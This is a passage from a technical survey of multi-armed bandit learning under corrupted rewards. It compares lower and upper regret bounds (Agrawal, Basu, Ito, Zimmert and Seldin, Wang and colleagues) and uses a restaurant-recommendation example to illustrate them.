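which is positive exactly when Δ(a) > ε/(1 − ε). An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which always picks the arm whose mean could plausibly be the highest, then picks arm a at most about log T times, divided by the square of this observed gap. For yes/no rewards the change at the threshold is thus abrupt, from regret proportional to T just below it to regret proportional to log T just above it.

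The table shows losses for the restaurant example, assuming 100,000 recommendations. The first two loss columns give the logarithmic lower bound, computed from the divergence between the observed distributions. The last column gives the loss that an adversary with a budget of 5,000 can force.

| Satisfied guests | No corruption | Random 5% | Budget of 5%, spent at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 56 | 281 | 5,000 |
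| 80% and 40% | 12 | 19 | 5,000 |

A steady 5% of false reviews hardly matters for the restaurants at 80% and 40%. An adversary with a budget can hide even this gap by moving both restaurants to 60%, which uses 0.2 of a unit per round. The budget lasts for only a quarter of the rounds, but if the adversary starts immediately, the platform has no earlier clean reviews to rely on and loses 0.4 on each wrong pick during those 25,000 rounds. Concentrating the corruption therefore lets the adversary harm instances with large gaps, which a constant rate barely affects.

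Chen and colleagues extend the upper bound of order εT to linear contextual bandits, in which the learner sees each arm's features before choosing and the mean reward is linear in those features. The part of their clean-reward regret that grows with T is of order εσ√(K log(1/ε)) · T, where σ is the noise level. This term does not depend on the range of the true rewards, which can be far larger than the noise. They also show that a prediction error of order εσ is unavoidable, which is consistent with the hidden gap of about 2.5εσ for Gaussian rewards at small ε.

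These algorithms for rewards between 0 and 1 can all use plain averages. But if a corrupted observation can take any value, a single one can move an average arbitrarily far. Niss and Tewari therefore use either a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest few per cent of an arm's observations, or the mean of the observations in the shortest interval that contains most of them. Their algorithm, crUCB, has regret of order √(KT log T) if ε is small enough. Its error bound is conservative because it covers an adversary that sees all the true rewards in advance. With 1% trimming and 100,000 rounds, the bound includes a lasting error of 0.34σ in an arm's estimated mean, which is more than ten times the largest gap between the means of Gaussian arms that 1% random corruption can hide.

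### Lower bounds for coins and for heavy tails

*Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) gives lower bounds, for two families of rewards, on how many times a learner must pick a bad arm whose gap is above the threshold. Its motivating example is a beekeeper who tests treatments against varroa mites by counting dead mites. The counts vary far more than a simple random model predicts, and the beekeeper sometimes miscounts, but nobody corrupts the data on purpose.

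The first family has yes/no rewards. The better arm succeeds with probability p and the worse one with probability 1 − p, so both have the same standard deviation σ. Basu and colleagues distinguish three ranges of the gap.

- If Δ ≤ 2σε/√(1 − 2ε), contamination can make the arms identical. For rewards of 0 and 1, σ equals ½√(1 − Δ²), and substituting this gives back the condition Δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε).
- If Δ lies between that threshold and 2σ, the number of picks depends on a reduced gap, (1 − ε)Δ − 2εσ, in place of Δ.
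- If Δ > 2σ, the learner needs at least ln T / [(1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε)] picks, which does not depend on the gap at all.

The constant in the middle range is too large. Without corruption, for success rates of 55% and 45%, the published formula requires about 94 ln T picks of the worse arm, but known algorithms attain the classical bound of about 50 ln T. For rewards of 0 and 1, the adversary lowers the better arm's observed success rate and raises the other's until they differ by D = (1 − ε)Δ − ε. The divergence between the two observed reward distributions is then exactly D · ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)). The published expression is about half of this for small gaps and small ε, though it is still correct that the bound depends on a reduced gap.

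The second family has heavy tails but no corruption. Basu and colleagues use Student distributions, which are bell-shaped like the normal distribution but produce extreme values much more often. For these, the learner has to pick an inferior arm at least

ln T · max{σ²/(51Δ²), 1/(4 ln(Δ/σ) + 22)}

times when the gap is larger than σ. With a gap of 100σ, that is about 0.025 ln T picks, against 0.0002 ln T for Gaussian arms. An extreme reward is weak evidence if both arms produce such rewards now and then. For Gaussian arms the total loss falls as the gap widens, but here it eventually rises, almost in proportion to the gap. Basu and colleagues treat heavy tails and corruption separately and do not give a lower bound for the two combined.

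The HuberUCB algorithm handles both at once. It estimates each mean with Huber's estimator, which limits the influence of any observation farther than a distance β from the centre. A small β protects against corruption but biases the estimate if the rewards are asymmetric. The regret is logarithmic when the gaps are large enough, but the threshold is high. For symmetric rewards with β = 4σ, the simplified guarantee requires Δ(p − ε) > 32σε, where p here is the probability that a true reward lies within 2σ of its mean. If p is only known to be at least ¾, the gap has to exceed 0.43σ at ε = 1% and 2.3σ at ε = 5%. The analysis also requires ε < 1/5.

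### The corrupted divergence

Agrawal and colleagues replaced these separate cases with one bound that applies to any family of reward distributions. The classical bound without corruption depends on how hard it is to tell arm a from a permitted arm that would be the best. With contamination, the adversary can disguise both. Let Pₐ be the true distribution of arm a. The corrupted divergence is

KL_ε(a) = min KL((1 − ε)Pₐ + εH, (1 − ε)Q + εH′),

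where the minimum is over all H and H′ and over all permitted distributions Q with a mean of at least μ*. Under the worst contamination, as T grows, the learner has to pick arm a at least about

ln T / KL_ε(a)

times. At ε = 0 this is the classical bound. The proof is again a comparison of two instances, except that the adversary now chooses the contamination in each of them.

Agrawal and colleagues state the theorem for learners that pick every inferior arm fewer than T^α times, for every α > 0, on every permitted instance and under every contamination. If the permitted instances include gaps below the threshold, the theorem is vacuously true, because such gaps force linear regret and no learner can meet this condition. For Gaussian rewards, an easy fix is to require good performance only on instances whose gaps exceed h. The second instance in the proof must then have a gap above h too,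 so it also needs a lower true mean for the formerly best arm. Lowering that mean by h adds no divergence, because contamination can keep the arm's observations exactly as they were, so the same bound follows.

The pair H and H′ that attains the minimum is called the least favourable pair. Huber derived a similar pair for hypothesis tests in 1965. If Pₐ and Q have densities p(x) and q(x), the ratio p(x)/q(x) measures how strongly an observation x favours Pₐ over Q, and the adversary limits this ratio.

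1. Where p/q is below some constant c, the adversary adds corrupted observations to arm a until the ratio rises to c.
2. Where p/q is above 1/c, it adds them to the alternative arm until the ratio falls to 1/c.
3. Everywhere else it adds nothing.

The constant c is chosen so that the corruption uses exactly the fraction ε. For Gaussian rewards the two limits mirror each other, so one constant is enough, but other families may need two. The false observations fall in the upper tail of the worse arm and the lower tail of the better arm, so the most harmful corruption resembles ordinary random variation. Wild outliers are less harmful because a careful learner can recognise them.

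For Gaussian rewards with known variance, Agrawal and colleagues give a formula for KL_ε that is in closed form except for c, which must be computed numerically. The table uses this formula.

| Gap | Picks per unit of ln T, no corruption | Picks per unit of ln T, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 32 | no finite number |
| 0.5σ | 8 | 76 |
| 1σ | 2 | 7.1 |
| 2σ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| very large | close to 0 | 0.57 |

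Corruption increases the number of picks enormously near the threshold and still triples it at a gap of 2σ. The last row is the limit 1/[(1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε)], the expression Basu and colleagues found for yes/no rewards with large gaps. Each observation is false with probability ε, so even the most extreme one is limited evidence. The learner must therefore pick a bad arm about 0.57 ln T times, however bad it is, so regret grows in proportion to the gap.

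### What CRIMED attains

The paper's algorithm, CRIMED, matches this bound, including the constant, for Gaussian rewards with known variance and gaps above h. It adapts IMED, an earlier algorithm for clean feedback, in two ways.

The first change is to estimate each arm's mean by the median of its observations. For symmetric distributions with a single peak, no other reasonable estimator has a smaller worst-case bias under Huber contamination. For Gaussian rewards this bias is h/2. Contamination can therefore lower the best arm's median by at most h/2 and raise another arm's by at most h/2, so the best arm still has the highest median if the gap between their means is more than h.

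The second change is to use the corrupted divergence in the index that decides which arm to pick. In each round, CRIMED computes for every arm

Nₐ · KL_ε(median of arm a − h, highest median) + ln Nₐ,

where Nₐ is the number of picks so far and KL_ε now takes the two means as its arguments. It picks the arm with the smallest value. Subtracting h restores the part of the gap that the worst contamination would hide. An arm has a small index if the learner has rarely picked it or if it might still be the best.

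CRIMED works for any ε below ½, but its regret is proven to match the lower bound only as T approaches infinity. Agrawal and colleagues also prove a bound for finite T, but the denominator of its main term is positive only if T is extremely large. With ε = 10% and a gap of 1σ, T would have to exceed about exp(exp(exp(361))). For realistic values of T, the evidence for CRIMED comes from simulations.

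Agrawal and colleagues show that nobody can construct a confidence interval for an arm's true mean from contaminated observations without a known upper limit on ε below ½, which settles a question that Wang and Ramdas had left open. Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that logarithmic regret is impossible without such a limit, but that seems too strong because a learner can rank arms without knowing their true means. With yes/no rewards, a UCB algorithm based on plain averages has logarithmic regret whenever the gap exceeds ε/(1 − ε), even though it never uses ε.

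Agrawal and colleagues expect the results to carry over to other symmetric distributions with a single peak. They leave open the case of asymmetric rewards, which is harder because the median can be far from the mean even without corruption. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) still cites these two papers for instance-dependent bounds under unbounded contamination.

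### The simulations

Basu and colleagues compared HuberUCB with Exp3 and two algorithms designed for heavy tails on three-armed bandits. They ran each experiment 100 times, at corruption rates of 0%, 3% and 5%. In one experiment, the arms followed Student distributions with means 0.1, 0.95 and 1, and the false observations were centred at 100 for the two worse arms and at −1,000 for the best. Another used Pareto distributions, which are heavy-tailed and asymmetric, with means 0.15, 0.3 and 0.57 and the same false observations. They report that HuberUCB had logarithmic regret throughout, after a short linear phase of forced exploration, while the regret of the other three grew linearly whenever there was corruption. A faster version of HuberUCB, which fully recomputes its estimates only when the number of observations reaches a power of two, did about as well except on the Pareto arms at high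 corruption.

Their experiment with yes/no rewards is harder to interpret. The true means were 0.1, 0.97 and 0.99, and the false rewards were almost always 1 for the first two arms and almost always 0 for the third. The gap of 0.02 between the best two arms is below the threshold at both corruption rates (0.031 and 0.053). At 5% corruption, the observed success rate is 97.1% for the second arm and 94.1% for the third. Two uncorrupted arms with those success rates would produce the same feedback, but then the second arm would be better. A learner that relies on the feedback alone cannot do well in both cases. HuberUCB may have had an advantage because it takes the variances as known, and the variance of a yes/no reward largely determines its mean.

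Agrawal and colleagues tested CRIMED on three Gaussian arms with means 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. They set ε = 1% and ran 100 repetitions of 10,000 rounds. In the mildest setting, the false observations had means of 1, 1 and 0.8, and the best arm still had the highest observed mean. In the second setting, they were centred at 10, 10 and −20. That lowers the best arm's observed mean to 0.79 and raises the second arm's to 0.99, so an algorithm that relies on averages will prefer the second arm and lose 0.1 per round. The third setting had the same centres but used Cauchy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean.

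The original IMED had linear regret in the second and third settings. CRIMED and the algorithm of Basu and colleagues had logarithmic regret in all three, and CRIMED's was lower. A variant of CRIMED without its initial phase of forced picks (about 110 per arm at this horizon) performed about as well, which suggests that the phase is needed only for the proof.

These experiments are a fair test against gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, but not against the worst case. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and ε = 1%, the threshold gap is about 0.013, but the smallest gap in the experiments was 0.1, nearly eight times as large. The false observations, at 10 and −20, also lie far from any true reward, whereas under the least favourable pair they would fall among plausible values.

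## Which gaps make an attack most harmful?

When regret is measured in true rewards, the loss that an adversary with a budget can force does not depend on the size of the gap, and under random corruption the gap matters mainly by whether it exceeds a threshold near ε. Sometimes the learner receives the corrupted rewards, as when an attacker slows down a network route. The adversary then gains nothing by making the arms equal, because a learner that picks among equal arms has no regret. The adversary has to leave a gap that the learner can fail to detect. Ito worked out how wide that gap should be, and the resulting bound depends on Δ.

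### Shrinking the gap instead of hiding it

The hard instances have K arms with yes/no rewards. One arm succeeds with probability ½ + Δ and the others with probability ½. For the first C/Δ rounds, the adversary lowers the best arm's success rate so that the gap falls from Δ to

Δ′ = √(ΔK/C).

It then stops, and the gap returns to Δ.

Reducing the gap from Δ to Δ′ uses Δ − Δ′ corruption per round on average. This is less than Δ, so a budget of C is enough for an attack of C/Δ rounds.

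During these n = C/Δ rounds, the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem with gap Δ′. As in any such problem, the loss is largest when the gap is near √(K/n), which here equals √(ΔK/C), and it is then about

K/Δ′ = √(Kn) = √(CK/Δ).

This is the minimax bound for a horizon of C/Δ rounds. The adversary uses its corruption budget to turn the first C/Δ rounds of an easy problem into the hardest uncorrupted problem of that length.

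Ito's proof uses a classical lemma about K instances that differ only in which arm is best. A learner that plays for at least K/Δ′² rounds loses at least K/(32Δ′) on one of them. Since the gap stays positive throughout, the best arm is still best under the corrupted rewards, and later rounds can only add to the loss.

Suppose a platform makes T = 1,000,000 recommendations among K = 10 restaurants. One satisfies 60% of its guests and the other nine satisfy 50%, so Δ = 0.1. A rival can spoil C = 1,000 meals, counting those spoiled at restaurants where the platform sends no guest. Over 10,000 rounds, the rival spoils about one in nine of the best restaurant's good meals, or about 684 in total, which shrinks the gap to √0.001, or about 0.032. Up to constants, the platform's regret is then at least 10/√0.001, or about 316, compared with 10/0.1 = 100 without corruption.

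A different remaining gap would do less damage. If the rival left a gap of 0.01, the platform could lose at most 100 in those 10,000 rounds. If the rival left the gap at its full 0.1, the platform would find the best restaurant after losing about 100. By spending its whole budget, the rival could make the attack last about 13,700 rounds, but this would raise the bound only slightly, from 316 to 370.

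The unused part of the budget also allows for random variation in the number of spoiled meals. Ito measures corruption by the shift in expected rewards, but the actual number of spoiled meals varies by about 25 in either direction around 684. In general, the unused part is at least √(K/Δ) standard deviations of this number. Ito's theorem assumes K ≥ 4 and Δ < ¼, so this is at least four standard deviations, and the attack almost never exceeds the budget even if the budget counts actual changes.

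### The same attack in clean rewards

Now suppose the rival fakes bad reviews instead of spoiling meals. The platform gets the same feedback and makes the same choices, but each wrong pick now costs the true gap of 0.1 instead of 0.032. The loss rises from 316 to 1,000, which is the whole budget. This holds for any gap at which the attack works, because a wrong pick costs Δ/Δ′ times as much in clean rewards, and

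(Δ/Δ′) · √(CK/Δ) = C.

Up to constants, shrinking the gap does as much harm in clean rewards as hiding it completely. With the constant from the lemma, the platform makes at least 10,000/32, or about 312, wrong picks during the attack. These picks lose about 10 in corrupted rewards and 31 in clean rewards.

### The four cases of the bound

The attack needs a budget large enough to prolong the search for the best arm and a horizon long enough to contain the attack. Ito treats the other cases separately. The table omits constants.

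| Condition | Gap the learner faces | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| T ≤ K/Δ² | √(K/T) in all rounds | √(KT) |
| T ≥ K/Δ² and C ≤ K/Δ | Δ in all rounds | K/Δ |
| K/Δ ≤ C ≤ ΔT | √(ΔK/C) for C/Δ rounds, then Δ | √(CK/Δ) |
| T ≥ K/Δ² and C ≥ ΔT | √(K/T) in all rounds | √(KT) |

Together, these cases give a lower bound on corrupted-reward regret of order

min{K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), √(KT)}.

The sum inside the braces is at most twice its larger term, so it is enough to prove the bound for each term in the range where that term is larger.

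The top two rows involve no corruption. In the top row, the horizon is too short for any learner to find a gap of Δ, and the hard instance has a gap wider than Δ. Ito's theorem allows this because it covers all problems whose gap is at least Δ. In the bottom row, the adversary has enough budget to keep the gap at √(K/T) for the full horizon. That gap gives the hardest problem without corruption over that horizon, so a larger budget cannot raise the bound.

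Ito proves a similar bound for learners that see the rewards of all K options after each choice, a problem called prediction with expert advice. The attack is the same, with log K in place of K. In the restaurant example, the bound without corruption is about 23, and the attack raises it to about 152. Here the upper bound matches up to a constant. The Hedge algorithm, which gives each option a probability that falls exponentially with its past losses, has regret at most 100 log K/Δ + 10√(C log K/Δ). According to Ito, this was the first theoretical evidence that such algorithms resist corruption better than choosing the option with the best record so far.

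### Finding the most harmful gap

The bound on corrupted-reward regret grows as the gap shrinks, but so does the loss without corruption. To see what the adversary adds, we can subtract one from the other. In the range where the attack works, the difference is

√(CK/Δ) − K/Δ.

It is largest at Δ = 4K/C, where it equals C/4. The table gives the values for the ten restaurants with C = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, again without constants.

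| Gap | Gap left by the attack | Rounds of attack | Budget used | Loss without corruption | Loss with corruption | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.045 | 5,000 | 776 | 50 | 224 | 174 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 10,000 | 684 | 100 | 316 | 216 |
| 0.04 | 0.020 | 25,000 | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.01 | no attack | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.001 | no attack | 0 | 0 | 3,162 | 3,162 | 0 |

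The peak is at a gap of order K/C, though its exact position means little when the constants are missing. At a gap of K/C, finding the best arm already causes regret of about C without any corruption. At smaller gaps Δ, the adversary can still add regret of at most order C, up to logarithms, but this is less than the K/Δ that the learner loses anyway. A lower bound that ignores constants is therefore unchanged by the addition.

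The most harmful gap is near the larger of K/C and C/T. The ratio C/T is larger once the budget C exceeds √(KT), which is 3,162 here. The bound then reaches its maximum of √(KT) at a gap of about C/T. It stays at that maximum for smaller gaps, but the loss without corruption grows, so corruption adds less. With C = 100,000, the added loss peaks at a gap of 0.1, where corruption raises the loss from 100 to 3,162. At a gap of 0.01, corruption raises it from 1,000 to 3,162.

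The value of 3,162 in the bottom row of the table comes from an instance with a gap of 0.0032. If the gap is exactly 0.001, the regret over a million recommendations is at most 1,000 without corruption, and the best attack is to widen the gap. With a budget of 1,000, the adversary can widen it to 0.002 in every round. This is still too narrow for the platform to detect, but missing the best restaurant now leads to a regret of up to 2,000. Ito's proof does not use this attack.

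With separate arms, a small gap also makes the clean problem hard, which masks part of the effect of corruption. In linear bandits, a small gap need not make the clean problem hard, because the rewards of one arm carry information about others. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) constructs instances with arbitrarily small gaps whose clean regret grows only as a fixed multiple of log T, because informative arms reveal the difference with little regret. For large enough C and T, corruption still forces a loss of order min{√T, √(C/Δ)} on these instances, so the attack becomes more harmful as the gap shrinks.

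### Are small gaps the worst case?

Which gaps are most harmful depends on which rewards count toward regret and on whether the adversary can choose when to use its budget. The table compares the settings for ten restaurants and a million recommendations, with either a budget of C = 100,000 or random corruption at ε = 10%. The values omit constants and logarithms. Under random corruption above the threshold, each value is the number of wrong picks, calculated from the observed gap (1 − ε)Δ − ε, multiplied by the true gap Δ.

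| Gap | No corruption | Clean rewards, budget | Corrupted rewards, budget | Clean rewards, random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 100,000 | 2,236 | 313 |
| 0.15 | 67 | 100,000 | 2,582 | 1,224 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,162 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,162 | 1,000 |

An adversary with corruption budget C can force the same loss, measured in clean rewards, at every gap above C/T, where T is the number of rounds. A lower-bound proof can therefore use whichever of these gaps is convenient. Gupta and colleagues use a gap of 1, while *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026), which considers arms that share d features, uses dC/(4T). Below C/T, smaller gaps allow less loss.

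With corrupted rewards, the total loss is largest when the gap is small, rising to √(KT) as the gap shrinks. But when the attack works for only part of the horizon, it multiplies the loss under clean feedback by √(CΔ/K), so the proportional increase is greater on easier problems, which have larger gaps. With the smaller budget of 1,000, corruption makes the loss about 4.5 times as large at a gap of 0.2, but only twice as large at 0.04.

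Under random corruption, the most harmful gaps are those just below ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.111 here. The loss at a gap of 0.1 is more than 300 times the loss at 0.2. At smaller gaps, the loss falls in proportion to the gap. An adversary with a budget produces no such jump, because it can concentrate its corruption in the opening rounds.

### How Tsallis-INF matches the bound

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm comes close to Ito's lower bound in every range. If all inferior arms have the same gap, the corrupted-reward regret in *Tsallis-INF* is at most of order

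K log T/Δ + √(CK log T/Δ),

which is Ito's expression with K log T in place of K. The algorithm also keeps its regret below 4√(KT) + 1 for any sequence of rewards, however much of it is corrupt. It needs to know neither C nor Δ nor T.

When an arm's estimated total reward is L below the leader's after t rounds, the algorithm picks that arm with probability about t/L². In the restaurant example, the attack leaves each inferior restaurant only 316 behind after 10,000 rounds. The platform therefore picks each one with probability 10,000/316², or about 0.1, which is still close to choosing among the ten restaurants at random. The algorithm then recovers without having to detect the attack. Over the next 10,000 rounds, the full gap adds 1,000 to the shortfall, and the probability falls to about 0.012, compared with 0.005 without the attack.

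The regret bound comes from combining a lower and an upper estimate of the corrupted-reward regret R. With n for the expected number of wrong picks, the lower estimate, which Zimmert and Seldin call the self-bounding property, is

R ≥ Δn − 2C.

For the upper estimate, the regret is, apart from smaller terms, at most a constant times the sum of √(p/t) over all rounds t and all inferior arms, where p is the probability of picking the arm in that round. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most about √(K log T · n). We therefore have

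R ≤ √(An), with A of order K log T.

The lower estimate implies n ≤ (R + 2C)/Δ. Substituting this into the upper one gives

R² ≤ (A/Δ)(R + 2C), and hence R ≤ A/Δ + √(2CA/Δ).

Without corruption, the inequality simplifies to R ≤ A/Δ, the usual logarithmic bound. With corruption, the budget allows more wrong picks, but the regret grows only with the square root of their number, which is why the bound contains the square root of C. The shortcut follows a general theorem by Ito. Zimmert and Seldin's proof treats each arm separately, which replaces K/Δ with the sum of 1/Δ(a) and gives a better bound when only a few arms are close to the best.

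The constants in the upper and lower bounds are still far apart. For ten restaurants with a gap of 0.1, a budget of 1,000 and a million rounds, the more precise version of the theorem guarantees a regret of at most about 7,400, while Ito's lower bound, with its factor of 1/32, is about 10. Just over half of the 7,400 comes from the term 28K log T, which depends on neither the gap nor the corruption. The worst-case guarantee for the same version is about 7,700, so knowing that the corruption is limited improves the guarantee very little at this scale.

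### A smaller logarithm

Masoudian and Seldin improved the corruption term by analysing the same algorithm more carefully. If all inferior arms have the same gap Δ, they replace log T under the square root with the larger of log(ΔT/C) and 1. In the restaurant example, this reduces the logarithm from 13.8 to 4.6. However, their theorem has larger constants, and the full guarantee is about 7,600, so the new bound is better only in larger problems.

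The original proof uses the most harmful probability for each arm and round separately. In the early rounds, these probabilities can add up to more than 1, which is impossible for a real learner. Masoudian and Seldin keep the total at 1 or less. The early rounds then contribute what they would in the worst-case bound, and only the later rounds contribute to the logarithm. Up to a logarithmic factor, this early phase lasts C/Δ rounds, which is also the length of Ito's attack.

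As C approaches ΔT, this phase lasts for the whole horizon. The logarithm disappears and the bound becomes the worst-case bound of order √(KT). With a large budget, the upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to constants at a gap near C/T, where corruption adds most to the loss. At wider gaps, they differ by a logarithmic factor.

### Where the square root carries over

The self-bounding argument uses little that is specific to Tsallis-INF. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds*, observe that it typically turns a bound of order R without corruption into one of order R + √(CR) with corrupted rewards. Reducing R therefore reduces both bounds. Their algorithm does this for arms with little noise by replacing 1/Δ(a) with roughly σ²/Δ(a) + 1, where σ² is the variance of arm a. For restaurants that satisfy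 99% and 98% of their guests, this reduces the contribution of the worse one from 100 to about 3, before constants and logarithms, and makes the corruption term about six times smaller. The instances in Ito's lower bound have success rates near one half, where yes/no rewards are noisiest.

The pattern does not hold for every algorithm that has a good regret bound without corruption. Ito points out that online mirror descent has no such guarantee for prediction with expert advice, although it is closely related to the methods that do.

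The bound is also weak when corruption continues at a constant rate ε, because C is then εT and the guarantee for Tsallis-INF grows at least as fast as √T, even at gaps where a UCB algorithm has logarithmic regret. Zimmert and Seldin discuss a related setting in which, after t rounds, the adversary may have altered at most tΔ(a)/4 observations of each inferior arm a and tΔ/4 of the best one. These changes can halve a gap on average but cannot remove it. An earlier algorithm, EXP3++, has regret on the order of a power of log T in this setting. Zimmert and Seldin also published a proof that Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret here, but they later found it incorrect and now list the question as open.

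## How much more can an adversary do if it sees the choice first?

Tsallis-INF and the BARBAT algorithm of Hu and Chen keep the corruption term at order C by picking arms at random. Their guarantees assume that the adversary commits to its corruption before the learner picks an arm. If the adversary sees the picked arm before choosing its corruption, the unavoidable loss rises from order C to order KC, even for a learner that knows C.

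### Why randomisation stops working

BARBAR's random picks dilute the corruption aimed at a rarely picked arm only if the adversary must choose its corruption before seeing the pick. If BARBAR picks an arm 1,000 times in an epoch of 100,000 rounds, an adversary with a budget of 100 that chooses first can shift that arm's average by only about 0.001. An adversary that sees the picks first can use the whole budget on those 1,000 observations and shift the average by 0.1.

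Algorithms like Exp3 have a similar weakness because they divide each observed reward by p, the probability of picking that arm, to keep the estimates for rarely picked arms unbiased. Di and Gu explain that a unit of corruption on such an arm shifts its estimate by 1/p. If the adversary moves first, this shift occurs only when the learner then picks the arm, which has probability p, so the expected shift is one unit. An adversary that sees the choice can wait until the learner picks the arm, so every unit of corruption shifts the estimate by the full 1/p.

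Seeing the choice first helps the adversary only if the learner randomises. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an adversary can predict a deterministic learner's next pick, so it can corrupt the best arm just when the learner is about to pick it.

### The lower bound of order KC

Wang and colleagues prove the bound for separate arms with any gap Δ. They credit the result to *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, where the proof uses a gap of 1 and needs no probability theory.

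1. Take K instances. In instance k, arm k pays Δ in every round and all other arms pay 0.
2. Whenever the learner picks the good arm, the adversary changes its reward from Δ to 0. This uses Δ of the budget, so the adversary can do it for C/Δ picks. Rounds in which the learner picks another arm cost the adversary nothing.
3. Until the learner has picked the good arm more than C/Δ times, it sees only zeros. Its picks therefore cannot depend on which instance it faces.
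4. Follow the learner through (K/2) · (C/Δ) rounds of zeros. Fewer than half of the arms can have received more than C/Δ picks, so at least K/2 arms have received C/Δ or fewer.
5. Choose an instance whose good arm is among these. The budget has lasted the whole time, and at least (K/2 − 1) · C/Δ of the picks went to arms that pay nothing.

Each of those picks loses Δ, so the regret is at least

(K/2 − 1) · (C/Δ) · Δ = (K/2 − 1) · C.

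With K = 10 arms, a budget of C = 100 and a gap of 0.1, the adversary can blank the good arm for 1,000 picks. After 5,000 rounds, at least five arms have had no more than 1,000 picks each. If one of them is the good arm, the learner has made at least 4,000 wrong picks and lost at least 400. The gap cancels out, as it does for corruption before the choice:

| Gap | Picks the adversary can blank | Rounds | Wrong picks | Loss |
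|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 400 |

The horizon has to be long enough for the attack. Wang and colleagues require only T > KC, which is enough for a gap of 1. But with a gap of 0.01, a learner loses at most 0.01 per round, so a loss of 400 takes at least 40,000 rounds.

As written, the proof gives nothing for two or three arms, and it chooses the instance after looking at the learner's picks, which works only for a deterministic learner. Choosing the good arm at random fixes both problems. Let the learner see zeros for KC/Δ rounds, and note the order in which the arms reach C/Δ picks. By the time the j-th arm gets there, the other j − 1 arms have already had C/Δ picks each. If the j-th arm is the good one, those picks have lost at least (j − 1)C. (An arm that never gets there leaves at least (K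 − 1)C/Δ picks for the others, so the loss is at least as large.) Averaged over the K possible good arms, the loss is at least

(K − 1) · C/2,

or 450 in the example. A learner that knows C and Δ can nearly attain this by trying the arms in random order and staying with each for just over C/Δ picks.

Measuring regret in corrupted rewards instead of true rewards does not help the learner when the adversary sees the choice first, although it does when the adversary moves first. The good arm keeps its true reward of Δ whenever the learner picks another arm, so each wrong pick loses Δ under either measure.

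### Widening the confidence intervals

A learner that knows C can match this bound with a small change to Successive Elimination. The algorithm still plays all remaining arms in turn. After N picks of each, it uses intervals with a half-width of

√(L/N) + C/N, where L = log(2KT/δ)

and δ is the permitted probability of failure. It drops an arm whose average is more than two half-widths below the highest average.

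The first term covers random variation, and the second covers corruption, since an adversary with a budget of C can change the sum of N observations by at most C and their average by at most C/N. The intervals therefore contain the true means with high probability whatever the adversary does, and the algorithm keeps the best arm. This argument doesn't depend on the order of play, so seeing the choice first gives the adversary no extra power over this algorithm.

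Lykouris and colleagues introduced these intervals for corruption that occurs before the choice, with a corruption term of order C/Δ(a) for each inferior arm a. Wang and colleagues keep the same rule but count the picks more carefully. The algorithm drops an arm with gap Δ once both terms of the interval's half-width are at most Δ/8.

- For √(L/N) to be at most Δ/8, N must be at least 64L/Δ².
- For C/N to be at most Δ/8, N must be at least 8C/Δ.

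The algorithm therefore picks the arm at most about 64L/Δ² + 8C/Δ times. Each pick loses Δ, which gives

64L/Δ + 8C.

The gap cancels out of the corruption term because the effect of a fixed corruption budget on an average of N rewards shrinks as 1/N. Halving the gap therefore doubles the picks needed to overcome the corruption but halves the loss from each. Random variation shrinks only as 1/√N, so halving the gap quadruples the picks needed to overcome it. The earlier analysis used 64(L + C)/Δ² picks, as if the effect of corruption also shrank as 1/√N. With C = 100 and a gap of 0.1, corruption accounted for 640,000 picks and a loss of 64,000 per arm in that analysis, compared with 8,000 picks and a loss of 800 in the new one.

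Summed over the inferior arms, the regret is at most of order KC + Σₐ log T/Δ(a). For ten arms and C = 100, the corruption term is at most 7,200, or 16 times the lower bound of 450. (The lemma in the paper has 6C/Δ where its proof has 8C/Δ. The smaller number is also correct, because the two arms in a comparison share one budget.)

Wang and colleagues also give a variant for gaps too small to detect within the horizon. It eventually stops eliminating arms and divides the remaining rounds equally among those left. Its regret is at most of order √(KT log T) + KC on any instance, and the corresponding lower bound is of order √(KT) + KC.

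Wang and colleagues' experiments support their theory less than they seem to. Ten arms have success rates from 0.9 down to 0.45, and the attacker has a budget of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 over 200,000 rounds. The paper reports sublinear regret for the new known-budget algorithms and poor performance under attack for the older ones. But while all ten arms remain, each gets at most 20,000 picks. With a budget of 9,000, the published rule then drops an arm only if its average is more than 0.9 below the highest, and the largest true gap is 0.45. Even with a budget of 6,000, the rule would eliminate no arms in 200,000 rounds if the observations were clean. The reported result is hard to reconcile with the rule as printed, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee at these budgets.

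### A factor of K between the two orders of play

The extra factor comes from how quickly the adversary uses its budget. A learner with no information about the arms can do no better than to choose among them evenly, so it picks the best arm in about one round in K. An adversary that sees the choice first can corrupt the feedback only in those rounds, which can make its budget last K times as long.

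The table covers both settings for a learner that knows C. The upper bounds omit constants, and the example has ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and C = 100.

| | Corruption before the choice | Corruption after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss forced by hiding the best arm | C(1 − 1/K) | (K − 1)C/2 |
| The same, in the example | 90 | 450 |
| Best upper bound | C + Σₐ log T/Δ(a) | KC + Σₐ log T/Δ(a) |
| Algorithm that attains it | Tsallis-INF | elimination with widened intervals |
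| Gap the adversary can hide in all T rounds | ε | about Kε |

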